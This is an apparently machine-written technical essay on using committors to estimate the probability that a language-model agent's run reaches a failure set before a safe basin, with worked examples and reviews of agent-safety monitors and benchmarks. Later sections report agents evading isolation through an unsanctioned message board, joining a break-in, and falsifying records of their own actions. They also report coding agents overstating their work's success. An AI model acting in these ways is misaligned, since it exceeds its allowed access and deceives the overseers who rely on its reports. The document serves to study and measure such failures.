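# Defining the safe basin and the failure set when applying committors to AI agents

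## What a committor says about an unfinished agent run

A committor is a function that gives, for every state of a random process, the probability that the process will reach one chosen set of states before it reaches another. Chemists use it to study rare changes in molecules, such as the probability that a half-folded protein will finish folding before it unfolds. It can also be applied to a language-model agent, which is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model writes an instruction, such as a search or a shell command, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model receives on the next turn. For a run that is halfway through a risky job, a committor can give the probability that it will end in damage before the agent gets back to harmless work, once someone has defined what counts as damage and what counts as getting back.

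A run is a sequence of states, where a state is everything about the agent and its environment that affects what happens next. The sequence is random because language models normally produce text by sampling from a probability distribution, and the tools, websites and people they interact with do not respond the same way every time. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compared ordinary runs of tool-using agents, with no deliberately added faults, each with another run of the same model on the same task. In 63.3% of cases, the run reproduced every public field of the other run's end state, though some of the pairs also differed by one line in the prompt. An unfinished run therefore has many possible futures, and it makes sense to ask what share of them go wrong.

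### Definition and equations

Call the set of states that count as a return to safe operation the safe basin, $A$, and the set of states that count as failure the failure set, $B$. The two share no state. Everything else is the intermediate region. Let $T_A$ and $T_B$ be the number of steps until a run first enters $A$ and $B$. The committor, as Aristoff, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *The fast committor machine*, write it, is

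$$q(x) = \Pr_x(T_B < T_A),$$

where the subscript means that the run starts from state $x$. With failure as $B$, a high value is bad news.

A run already in $A$ has returned, so $q$ is 0 there. In $B$ it is 1. From an intermediate state the run takes one more step and lands in some state $y$ with probability $P(x,y)$, and from $y$ its chance of failing first is $q(y)$. This gives

$$q(x) = 0 \text{ on } A, \qquad q(x) = 1 \text{ on } B, \qquad q(x) = \sum_y P(x,y)\,q(y) \text{ elsewhere.}$$

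The committor's value at an intermediate state is the average of its values at the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

Only the first arrival matters, so the calculation can treat $A$ and $B$ as absorbing, meaning that a run never leaves either one after entering it. A real agent that returns to normal work carries on and may be in trouble again ten minutes later, but $q(x)$ doesn't include that second episode. The eventual failure probability $F(x)$ is the probability that a run ever reaches $B$, with any number of returns to $A$ on the way, and it is never smaller than $q(x)$.

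Suppose an agent has the job of cleaning up old database backups, and it has started deleting files without making sure that a newer copy exists. From this risky state, each step takes it back to normal work with probability 0.6, causes permanent loss of data with probability 0.1, and leaves it where it is with probability 0.3. (The numbers are invented.) The averaging equation becomes

$$q = 0.6 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.3\,q,$$

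so $0.7q = 0.1$ and $q = 0.1/0.7$, about 0.14. Of a hundred runs that get into this state, about fourteen will lose data before they return to normal. The figure is higher than the 0.1 risk of a single step because an agent that stays put faces the same risk again.

The 0.3 doesn't affect the committor, which depends only on the ratio of 0.1 to 0.6. The committor therefore doesn't measure how long an episode lasts. If the agent were ten times slower, with probabilities 0.06, 0.01 and 0.93, the committor would still be one in seven, but the episode would last about fourteen steps on average instead of one and a half.

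With several intermediate states there is one such equation for each, and linear algebra solves them together. Put the probabilities of moving from one intermediate state to another into a matrix $Q$, and the probabilities of entering $B$ on the next step into a column $r$. Then $q = Qq + r$, and therefore

$$q = (I-Q)^{-1} r.$$

The inverse exists as long as a run that starts anywhere in the intermediate region is certain to leave it eventually. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the expected number of steps that a run starting in $i$ will spend in $j$ before it leaves the region. The committor for a run starting in $i$ is the sum over $j$ of these expected numbers, each multiplied by the risk of failing on a visit to $j$.

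To see this at work, add an earlier state to the backup example, in which the agent is still drawing up its list of files to delete. From there it returns to normal work with probability 0.5, moves on to deleting with 0.2, and keeps drafting with 0.3. With drafting first and deleting second,

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad r = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad (I-Q)^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.43 & 0.41 \\ 0 & 1.43 \end{pmatrix}, \quad q \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.04 \\ 0.14 \end{pmatrix}.$$

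An agent that is drafting cannot lose data on its next step, but about one such run in twenty-five will lose data before it returns. A check of only the next action would miss this. The method also works for many more than two states. *From high-dimensional committers to reactive insights* (Strand, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) solves the continuous-time version of these equations for a model of a genetic switch with several million states.

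One can also estimate $q$ at a single state without knowing any transition probabilities, by restarting the process from that state many times and counting the outcomes. Ma and Li (2024), in *Reaction Coordinates are Optimal Channels of Energy Flow*, give 50 to 100 restarts as typical for molecules, where each simulation takes a lot of computation. For the deleting state above, 100 restarts would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.035, so an estimate anywhere from 0.11 to 0.18 would be unsurprising. With agents, the harder part is restarting. A disk snapshot restores the files but does not recall an email that has already been sent, so this method mostly needs a simulated environment.

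### What the state has to contain

The averaging equation relies on the Markov assumption that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state. Without it, two runs that arrived at $y$ by different routes could have different chances of reaching the failure set before the safe basin, so $q(y)$ would have no single value.

For a language-model agent, the assumption is plausible only if the state includes a great deal. A model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the distribution of each token depends on all the tokens before it. The state must therefore include the whole context window, which is all the text the model currently receives. It must also include the files the agent can change, the credentials it holds and the condition of the outside systems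 it touches. If two agents' models receive exactly the same text, including a command to delete a backup, but one agent's password has just expired, their chances of losing data are very different.

A state this detailed almost never occurs twice, so nobody can count how often one such state leads to another. Working models use a summary instead, which can leave out past events that still affect the outcome. Suppose the label "deleting" in the backup example covers both agents that checked for a second copy, whose committor is 0.02, and agents that did not, whose committor is 0.26. If the two groups are equally common, an observer who records only the label will find that 14% of runs reach the failure set first. This figure is wrong for both groups, and it will fall if more agents start checking.

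This kind of memory appears in real agent logs. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, sorted the steps of agent runs into five levels of risk and predicted the next level. Their predictions were right 75.3% of the time using the current level alone, 81.6% with the level before it added, and 83.6% with one more, and a statistical test rejected the Markov property. They still kept the one-step model, because on their 72 test runs a monitor with a longer memory caught the same share of violations with the same share of false alarms. This is a fair reason to keep an alarm simple, but it is weaker support for the probabilities themselves, since an alarm only needs dangerous states to score above a threshold.

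The choice of test matters too. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits Markov chains to agent logs, reports two tests on 15 synthetic data sets from a process with a two-step memory. Directly comparing one-step and two-step models revealed the longer memory in all 15 sets, while comparing the times at which runs succeeded in the data and in the fitted chain revealed it in none.

### The same quantity in other fields

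In computer science, probabilistic model checking is the automatic calculation of how likely a random system is to satisfy a logical formula. One of its basic operators is "until", written $\mathbf{U}$, and with it the committor is

$$\mathcal{P}_{=?}\,[\,\neg A \;\mathbf{U}\; B\,],$$

the probability that the run stays out of $A$ until it reaches $B$. A run that starts in $A$ breaks the condition at once, which gives 0, and a run that starts in $B$ meets it at once, which gives 1.

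*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) monitors agents by the probability that a run never enters an unsafe state. The complement is the probability of "true until unsafe", where "true" places no condition on the run before it fails. If $B$ is the set of unsafe states, this equals $F(x)$. A safe basin $A$ adds the condition that the run must not enter $A$ before it fails, so replacing "true" with "not $A$" gives $q(x)$. Anyone with a model checker and a fitted chain can compute both.

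Control theorists use a "reach-avoid" probability, the chance that a system enters a target set before it enters an unsafe one. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) computes it within a time limit by making both sets absorbing, so that the process stays in whichever it enters first, and finding where the process is at the end. The target here is $A$, whereas chemistry usually describes a transition into $B$. If there is no time limit and every run ends in one set or the other, this probability is $1-q$.

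### Where the two sets come from

Ma and Li trace the committor to Lars Onsager's 1938 work on ion recombination. Onsager wanted to know how likely two oppositely charged ions some distance apart are to come back together rather than drift apart for good. In 1978 van Kampen extended the idea to Markov processes that move between two stable states, and called it the splitting probability. Around 2000 it became the standard measure of progress for slow molecular changes, with $q = 0.5$ marking the point where a molecule is equally likely to go either way. Transition path theory then made the committor central to a general account of rare transitions. The theory uses the committor and the system's long-run behaviour to derive how often the system crosses from $A$ to $B$ and which states it tends to pass through.

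Chemists usually find $A$ and $B$ in nature. Many molecules are metastable, meaning that they spend a long time in one form and then switch quickly to another, and the two forms correspond to $A$ and $B$. The forms exist wherever chemists draw the edges of the sets, but chemists still have to draw them. *All Paths All at Once* (2026), for instance, measures how far a configuration has moved from one form to the other and puts the edges at 0.2 and 0.8 of the way.

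An agent's failure set need not correspond to any distinct pattern in its behaviour. An agent that has wiped the last copy of a database may carry on working as smoothly as before, and on the disk the operation looks the same as deleting a scratch file. It counts as a failure because somebody needed the database. The safe basin is a little easier to identify from behaviour, since agents do settle into routine work, but someone still has to decide how much must be back to normal before the agent counts as having returned. Both sets depend partly on decisions about what matters, and so does every value of $q$.

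The committor also depends on the process. *All Paths All at Once* points out that its committor describes the random procedure used to sample configurations, not Newtonian motion. Similarly, an agent's committor belongs to one combination of model, prompt, tools and environment, or to a chain fitted to the agent's logs. A new version of the model requires a new calculation even if $A$ and $B$ stay the same.

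### How far the idea has reached AI

Researchers have already applied some related methods to AI models. Dorman and colleagues used transition path sampling, a chemists' technique for collecting rare trajectories, to estimate how often a small story-writing model produces very hard-to-read text. However, they use a score for the finished text rather than tracking which of two sets is reached first. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) proposes, as future work, estimating committors for the diffusion models that generate protein structures.

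Several approaches to language-model agents are closely related to the committor. SafetyDrift and ProbGuard model the approach to an unsafe state but have no safe basin. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) covers the probability of entering an unsafe set within a given number of steps. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) trains a predictive safety monitor together with a policy for getting out of danger. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has a three-state model in which an agent makes an error and then either recovers or fails. Its numbers are illustrative, and it uses $q$ for the error rate.

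As of autumn 2026, no published study of language-model agents appears to name a committor and justify both of its sets. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* probably comes nearest. Its chains end in either success at the task or fatal failure. For a single intermediate state, its formula for eventual success has the same form as the $0.1/0.7$ above, with success in place of loss. Most of its tests use simulated runs. Success at a task also differs from a return to safe operation, since an agent can finish its assigned clean-up and still hold the password to the live database.

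## Choosing what counts as failure

The backup agent's failure set could begin at any of several moments. Suppose the agent is told to delete old backups but never the last copy of a database. At step 12 it states, without checking, that every file on its list has a newer copy. At step 15 it sends a command to delete a file that is in fact the last copy. The storage system carries out the command but keeps deleted files recoverable for seven days. Nobody recovers the file in that time, so it is permanently lost. Three weeks later the live database breaks, and the company discovers that it has no backup to restore.

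The first risky step here is step 12. The damage becomes unrecoverable a week after step 15, when the agent may have long finished its job, and the visible consequence comes even later. A committor could give the probability of reaching any one of these points before returning to safe operation, and these probabilities could be very different.

Failing at the task is separate from the safety failures in $B$. Singapore AISI (2026), the country's AI safety institute, warns that an agent that fails at its task can look safe because it leaks nothing, and that a successful final output can hide data mishandled earlier in the run. The definition of $B$ therefore has to cover what happens during the run as well as how it ends.

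### Attempt, breach or harm

An attempt occurs when the agent sends the forbidden command, a breach when the command takes effect, and harm when somebody loses data they needed. Each stage in this example requires the one before, so starting $B$ at an earlier stage can only raise the committor.

Whether an attempt occurs depends mostly on the agent. If the storage system rejects the command because a password has expired, the agent has behaved just as badly as if the command had worked, and the password may be valid tomorrow. Attempts are also more common than harms, so there is more data on them, and they appear in the log immediately. But if every attempt counts as failure, the failures include runs in which access controls prevented the harm, so the committor overestimates the danger of the system as a whole.

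People ultimately care about harm, but it is rare, arrives late and depends on luck. Two runs that are identical up to step 15 could get different labels because a disk broke three weeks later in only one of them. For the backup agent, a breach is probably the best default because it happens at a definite time and anyone can check for it by looking at the storage.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, put their labels earlier. Their benchmark contains 596 agent runs, 430 of them risky and 166 safe, in which nobody is attacking the agent or asking it to do harm. Most are synthetic, and the risky ones among these started as safe runs into which a model inserted between one and three mistakes. Annotators look for each step where the agent goes wrong and ask five questions in a fixed order:

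1. Did the user authorise the action?
2. Could the system carry it out?
3. Did the agent have evidence for its claims about the outside world?
4. Did it follow the required procedure before acting?
5. Did it keep track of what had already happened?

The first "no" determines the label. The benchmark has 978 of these risk steps.

The label depends on what the agent did wrong at that step, regardless of the outcome. Sending an unauthorised email gets the same label whether or not it leaks anything private. Trying to edit a document with read-only access also counts, although the edit cannot succeed. Under these rules, step 12 of the backup run would probably already be a risk step, because the agent made a claim without evidence.

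Counting an unsupported claim as failure is useful for finding mistakes, but it is too early for most committors. Some agents that make such a claim will check it before they act, and sometimes the claim will turn out to be true. The committor can measure how dangerous the step is only if the step is in the intermediate region, because putting it in $B$ sets the committor to 1 by definition.

*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) presents BOA, a tool that searches through the different courses a run could take and estimates the probability that the agent stays safe. BOA counts a malformed tool call as safe because the call never reaches the environment, whereas HINTBench can count one as a risk step. Lin and colleagues note that BOA's rule could inflate the scores of weaker models, although the model it affected most, the small Llama-3.1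 8B, still scored lowest of the four they tested.

The same model often retried after an invalid call. A malformed command to delete the last copy may therefore be neither a failure nor a safe ending, because the next command could be well formed. In a committor calculation it can stay in the intermediate region, where its value depends on how often the retry succeeds.

The choice of what counts as failure can greatly change the number of failures. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Counting only the agents that joined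 the attack as failures, rather than all those that used the board, lowers the total by more than 40%. Both groups are small shares of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched.

Many of the agents also discussed altering the records of their own actions. METR found clear interest in this in at least 20% of its transcripts, which came only from agents that had used the board. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scoring. Agents successfully falsified records of their actions in only about 7% of the transcripts. The failure rate for these runs therefore ranges from about 7% if $B$ starts at the completed act to around 50% if it starts at interest, judged by the looser criteria.

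Assigning the harm to individual runs is harder. The first agent to run code on Hugging Face's servers built on work that others had shared. If $B$ means that any agent has broken in, every run in the shared environment enters $B$ at the same moment, including runs that had nothing to do with the break-in. If $B$ means that the run's own agent has broken in, some of the 700 may never reach $B$, even though they helped. When agents work together, the definition of $B$ has to specify whose action counts.

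### Damage that someone can repair

A run in the model never leaves $B$, which suits permanent damage best. If $B$ contains only permanent loss, the seven days after the deletion belong to the intermediate region. Suppose that on each of those days there is a 0.2 chance that someone notices the missing file and restores it, and that a restore counts as a return to safe operation. The committor just after the deletion is then

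$$q = 0.8^7 \approx 0.21.$$

With one day left, $q$ is 0.8, so the state has to include the number of days remaining. If every deletion of a last copy counts as failure, $q$ is 1 from the moment of the deletion and the countdown doesn't matter.

There are good reasons to count damage that someone later repairs. Restoring a deleted backup takes work, and the company has no backup until that work is done. The agent may also have had no part in the repair, so leaving the damage out of $B$ gives the agent credit for its colleagues' alertness. Some damage also only looks reversible. The owner of a leaked file can take it down, but may never find out who copied it. But many systems have an undo function so that mistakes don't matter much, and a definition that ignores this will exaggerate the danger. A team comparing two agents should probably count every deletion, while a team that wants to know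 how much data it will lose should count only the permanent ones.

$B$ could start at the step after which a run cannot recover. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, looked for this step in 170 failed runs (the first release, described in Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, had 115). Their annotators marked a failure wherever the agent did not make progress towards a correct outcome. They then chose the critical failure, the earliest one from which the agent did not recover.

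The first failure and the critical one can be far apart. In one run, an earlier data set had put the failure at step 3, where an agent could not access some documents online. The system switched to a different agent and carried on. Barke and colleagues put the critical failure at step 33, where the second agent tried to read a file that was not there because the agent had saved it somewhere else. In their data, the 44 runs from Magentic-One, a system in which several agents share a job, contain 295 failures, and 68% of the runs have at least two.

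These are mostly failures at a task, which need not harm anyone. Using the critical step to define $B$ also poses a problem. The annotators knew how each run ended, so they could see that the agent did not recover. Barke and colleagues also call the step "unrecoverable", a stronger claim, because it covers every way the run could have continued. An agent that looks for a file in the wrong place might well find it on another attempt, so the committor at step 33 could have been far below 1. Estimating it would require data on runs that recovered from similar mistakes, but all 170 runs are failures.

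Whether a state belongs to $B$ must depend only on the state, so a label based on how the run ended cannot define $B$. Such a label can still suggest where to look for a point of no return, a state from which the probability of failure exceeds a high threshold such as 0.85.

### Failure as a state or an event

Whether repaired damage counts as failure depends partly on whether we define failure as a state or an event. "The last copy is missing" describes a state of the storage, which someone can check at any time and which ends if the file comes back. If failure is instead the event "the agent deleted the last copy", restoring the file doesn't change the fact that it happened.

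An event also causes trouble if the state doesn't record it. In the earlier example, an agent in the deleting state returned to normal work with probability 0.6, lost data with probability 0.1, and stayed in that state with probability 0.3. Suppose the model's states describe only what the agent is doing now, and the agent goes straight back to normal-looking work after losing the data. In the log, it then returns to normal work with probability 0.7 and never fails, so the committor calculated from the log is 0 instead of 0.14.

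One solution is to add a flag to the state that starts at 0 and switches permanently to 1 when the event happens. $B$ is then the set of states in which the flag is 1. This adds little to the calculation, because we can merge those states into a single absorbing state.

Another is to attach the event to the step between two states. Let $e(x,y)$ be the probability that a step from $x$ to $y$ includes the event. For an intermediate state,

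$$q(x) = \sum_y P(x,y)\,\bigl[\,e(x,y) + (1-e(x,y))\,q(y)\,\bigr].$$

In the example, one in seven of the apparent returns to normal work includes a loss, so $e = 1/7$ for that step. Then $q = 0.7 \times 1/7 + 0.3q$, so $q$ is again about 0.14.

Some failures depend on a sequence of events. An agent's job may include both reading a customer's file and emailing outsiders, but an agent that reads the file and then sends an email may have leaked the file. The state needs a flag that becomes 1 when the agent reads the file, so that an email can count as a failure only after that.

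### One failure set or several

A single failure set is simple, and it makes the most of scarce data because every kind of failure counts towards the same total. But it treats a file that someone restores after an hour the same as one that is lost permanently.

If the 0.1 in the earlier example is the probability of deleting a last copy that the storage system then keeps for a week, the committor for any such deletion is still 0.14. The committor for permanent loss is $0.14 \times 0.21$, or about 0.03, where 0.21 is the probability that a deletion becomes permanent. If a permanent loss is a thousand times as bad as a restore, permanent losses account for more than 99% of the expected harm despite being rarer, but the single figure of 0.14 doesn't distinguish them from deletions that are restored.

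Each level of severity needs its own calculation, in which milder failures remain in the intermediate region. If the deletion and the permanent loss are both absorbing in the same calculation, the calculated probability of permanent loss is 0, because every run that would have reached it has already stopped at the deletion. The same problem can occur with different kinds of failure. An agent that loses some data may then leak the rest, and a calculation that stops at the first failure misses the leak.

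Using several sets leaves fewer failures in each to learn from and may make the labels less reliable. On the synthetic runs in HINTBench, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 80 out of 100 at telling risky runs from safe ones. Its score fell to 46 when it also had to locate the risky steps and sort them into five types, and to 36 with twelve types. This evidence is only indirect, because the types are kinds of mistake and not levels of severity, but it is a reason to start with two levels instead of six.

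### Who applies the label

Someone or something has to decide whether a given state is in $B$. The simplest method is a rule, such as a program that compares each command with a list of forbidden ones. A rule is fast and gives the same answer every time, but it can't distinguish deleting the last copy from deleting any other backup if the commands look alike. A check of the environment can, for example by querying the storage system after each deletion to see whether another copy exists. That check still doesn't show whether the owner had agreed to the deletion.

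People can take such things into account, but they are slow and don't always agree. AgentRx's annotators spent 20 to 24 minutes on a typical run and 62.5 hours in total. For HINTBench, three annotators decided whether each of 1,147 candidate runs was good enough to include, and they agreed unanimously on 71%. Wang and colleagues used only the runs that all three accepted, so the benchmark leaves out disputed cases, which real logs are likely to contain.

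A language model can also act as the judge. It is much cheaper than a person and can read the whole context, but it makes more mistakes. In HINTBench, trained people correctly cleared 89% of the safe synthetic runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 cleared 76%. The model's instructions to lean towards "unsafe" when in doubt may account for part of the gap. With the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 cleared 88% of the safe runs but caught only 76% of the risky ones, while Sonnet caught 87.5%.

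AgentRx runs a series of rule-based and model-based checks and gives the results to a model judge. The best versions found the same critical step as the human annotators in about 88% of runs from Flash, a system for diagnosing cloud failures, and about 36% of runs from Magentic-One. The median run had three steps for Flash and 33 for Magentic-One.

Lin and colleagues make the judge part of what they measure. A BOA score applies to a particular combination of model, sampling method, prompt, environment and judge, together with a probability threshold below which the search ignores runs. The score is the share of the remaining probability on runs the judge labels safe. The two best models averaged 0.53 and 0.52, and a slightly different judge could easily reverse their order. Lin and colleagues also removed prompts for which the judge could not label the outputs reliably.

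If the judge's verdict defines $B$, replacing the judge changes the committor $q$ even when the agent behaves as before. The alternative is to define $B$ as the actual breach or harm and treat the judge as an imperfect way of detecting it. This is closer to what most people want to know, but it requires an estimate of how often the judge is wrong.

### How judge errors add up

Even a very accurate judge can do badly when one verdict is enough to put a run in $B$ for good. Suppose that it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps, independently of one another. The probability that it flags at least one step in a harmless run of 100 steps is

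$$1 - (1-0.001)^{100} \approx 0.095.$$

Suppose a judge checks every step of a 100-step run, and the run counts as a failure if the judge flags any step. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless step in 1,000, and its errors are independent, about 9.5% of harmless runs would count as failures. If 1% of runs truly fail and the judge catches all of them, about nine in ten recorded failures would be false. To wrongly fail no more than 1% of harmless runs, the judge could wrongly flag only about one step in 10,000.

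Over a short episode the effect is small, because the judge has few chances to make a mistake. Let $r$ be the probability of failing on the next step, $s$ the probability of staying in the same state, and $\varepsilon$ the judge's false-positive rate. For a single intermediate state, the committor that the labels produce satisfies

$$q = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)(r + sq).$$

With $r = 0.1$, $s = 0.3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the measured committor is 0.144 and the true one is 0.143. If the agent is ten times slower, the true committor doesn't change, but the measured one rises to 0.155. If it is a hundred times slower, so that an episode lasts about 143 steps, the measured committor is 0.25. Imperfect labels therefore make the measured committor depend on the length of the episode.

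A judge's errors are unlikely to be independent, because it may flag the same harmless command every time it appears. In 100 runs of 100 steps, an error rate of 0.1% per step means ten false flags, and if all ten fall in one run, only 1% of the runs are wrongly labelled. The error rate per step is therefore not enough to work out how many runs are wrongly labelled, so it is better to measure false positives on whole harmless runs as well.

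If the judge overlooks that the last copy is missing at one step, it can still detect this at the next. But evidence of an event such as a leaked password may be visible at only one step. METR used a language model to search its transcripts for falsified actions and found 96 with clear evidence, but the search missed several cases that the investigators knew about.

Confirming each flag before the run enters $B$ can reduce false positives. For the backup agent, a program could check the storage system whenever the judge flags the last copy as gone. Asking the same model again would probably help less, since it is likely to repeat its mistake.

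## Choosing what counts as a return to safe operation

A model can predict failures without a safe basin. SafetyDrift (Dhodapkar and Pishori, March 2026) does this, and its results show why leaving out the safe basin matters.

### A model with no way back

Dhodapkar and Pishori gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 40 tasks in a simulated environment, ten each in data handling, system administration, research and communication, and code debugging. Each task came with three to five tools, files of varying sensitivity and some natural opportunity for the agent to go wrong. The agent attempted most tasks several times, producing 357 traces (step-by-step records of runs) with 2,947 steps.

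After each step, the model describes the agent's situation with three variables:

- data exposure, the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, in five levels from none to credentials
- tool escalation, the most powerful kind of tool it has used so far, in four levels from read-only to network access
- reversibility, in three levels from fully reversible to irreversible

Twelve rules assign each of the 60 combinations to one of five risk levels, using the first rule that fits. An agent that has read sensitive data is at least "mild". If it has also used the network, it is "critical", and if its actions are irreversible as well, it is "violated". An agent that reads a customer's file and then sends an email therefore reaches "violated", which is the failure set $B$.

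The transition probabilities come from 2,375 steps in 285 training runs. A dash means that the matrix has no such move.

| From | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Mild | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 1.00 |

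The risk level never falls, and "violated" is the only level that a run can't leave. A run that continues long enough is therefore certain to reach it, so the eventual failure probability $F(x)$ is 1 from every level. Dhodapkar and Pishori say this follows from the design of the state, and that it applies to agents left running indefinitely, whereas real agents finish their tasks and stop. They instead consider the probability of a violation within five steps.

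With all the tasks pooled, that probability is 46.3% from "mild" but 29.5% from "critical". The lower level looks more dangerous because "mild" steps come disproportionately from communication tasks, all of which ended in a violation. Using a separate matrix for each category removes the anomaly.

| Category | Runs with a violation | Probability of violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 of 100 | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
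| Data handling | 80 of 100 | 56% to 67% from any level |
| System administration | 4 of 90 | below 5% from any level |
| Code debugging | 2 of 67 | below 5% from any level |

By their threshold of 0.85, "mild" and "elevated" are points of no return in communication tasks, and the other categories have none.

The monitor looks up the five-step probability for the current risk level and task category, and raises an alarm if that probability is too high. On 72 test runs it caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of violations and flagged 38.2% of the safe runs.

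The task category alone could account for this result. The test set kept the proportions of the full data, so it should contain about 20 communication runs, all with violations, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 of them with violations. Flagging every run in these two categories, without examining any steps, would catch 36 of the 38 violations and flag 4 of the 34 safe runs, which gives the same two percentages.

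Another weakness is that the labels depend mostly on which tool the agent used and how sensitive the files were. An email sent after reading private data counts as a violation whatever it says, even if the agent removed every name. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks, where sending messages is often the job. The five-step probabilities also assume the Markov property, which their own test rejected.

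A later monitor, *DreamGuard* (2026), carries forward a summary of the whole run instead of a single risk level. Its reported false positive rate is 3.7% on a benchmark also called SafetyDrift.

### Variables that only increase

Suppose we add a safe basin to this model by letting $A$ be the "safe" level. $A$ is then not empty, but no run that leaves it ever returns, so the committor is 1 at "mild", "elevated" and "critical".

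Data exposure and tool escalation record the highest level so far, so neither can fall. An agent that reads one customer's record at step 2 and then spends a month correcting spelling mistakes is still at least "mild". Reversibility has the opposite problem because, as the update rule is written, each step's value replaces the last one. A permanent deletion followed by a harmless edit would therefore count as fully reversible. This could let the risk level fall, although the published matrix contains no such move.

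In information-flow control, a computer security technique, every piece of data has a sensitivity label, and anything computed from it inherits the most restrictive label among the inputs. Sensitivity can therefore only increase as data is combined. "Label creep" is the gradual spread of these restrictive labels through the system. The basic planner in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) applies the same rule to an agent's whole context, so one secret message makes everything the model writes afterwards secret.

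Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep in groups of 5 to 20 agents. They counted the tool calls that introduced a high-sensitivity label or ran under one. The count was lower when agents had direct links to each other and when only a few agents had the sensitive tools. But labels accumulated even when every agent could communicate directly with the agents it needed. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes as a controlled exception that permits a specified release of sensitive information.

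A committor's safe basin $A$ should similarly depend on what the agent can do now. Once an agent has read secrets, "has read secrets" stays true permanently, but "can still disclose secrets" can become false, for example if someone clears the agent's context and memory and removes its network access. The permanent flag is still useful for defining the failure set $B$.

A fitted model can hide the fact that $A$ is unreachable. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* adds one to every transition count so that a move missing from the logs doesn't automatically get a probability of zero. Take a single intermediate state where the logs contain nine stays, one failure and no returns. The adjusted counts are ten, two and one, so the committor is

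$$q = \frac{2}{2+1} \approx 0.67.$$

If a return is impossible, the true value is 1. The adjustment has invented the third of runs that appear to recover.

### Candidates for the safe basin

The simplest candidate for $A$ is a finished task, but agents often say they have finished when they haven't. The state must therefore include the result of an independent check, so that we can decide whether a run is in $A$. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts the misleading claims that coding agents make about their work, and 235 of them (69.3%) overstate the work's success. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had put them on the wrong branch for the user's request.

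An agent can also finish a task unsafely. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) made tools fail while agents were working, including tools that back up files or scan them for private data. In 50 runs, the agent then performed a sensitive operation without the required protection, and in 39 of those runs it still completed the task. The state therefore also needs a record of which protections the task required and whether they were in place when the agent performed the operation.

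A stricter criterion for return is that the damage has been undone. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can write it back without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. If any of these is not met, the agent can at best compensate, for instance with a refund, and someone has to accept the remaining difference.

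A database can also look restored when data has been lost. In one of their tests, deleting a newly created table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also destroyed a row added in the meantime. A comparison with a snapshot from before the action would have missed the loss. The state therefore has to include changes other people have made since the agent acted, as well as the saved copy and who has seen the data.

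An agent is much easier to restore than its environment. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a program can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but can only partly reverse changes to the outside world. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, finds that methods for reversing external effects such as payments are especially rare.

Restoring only the agent's context or only the environment can create new problems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that if an agent's context goes back to a point before it sent a request, the agent may send a slightly different version that the server treats as new. A customer could then receive two refunds. If the environment goes back but the agent keeps its notes, *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) cautions that some of those notes may no longer be true.

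Releasing credentials, such as passwords and access keys, limits what an agent can do next but doesn't repair anything it has already done with them. The state must record whether each credential still works, including any new keys the agent created with the old ones. It is best to check this with the system that issued them, since deleting a password from the agent's memory may not remove every trace. In one of *MemCut*'s (2026) deletion tests on MemoryBank, a long-term memory system for agents, ordinary retrieval missed 80 to 85% of the facts that were still recoverable from the store. Revoking a password makes it useless even if the agent remembers it, but personal information such as a customer's home address can't be revoked.

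Handing control to a person can also count as a return, but only if the state shows that the person has accepted and that the agent's processes have stopped. An unread message achieves neither. Suppose the backup agent deletes the last copy of a database and then hands over to a colleague, with two days left to recover it. If the handover counts as a return, the committor drops to 0 while the database is still missing, so anyone interested in the loss itself has to keep following the run. This definition also gives an excellent score to an agent that immediately hands over every task.

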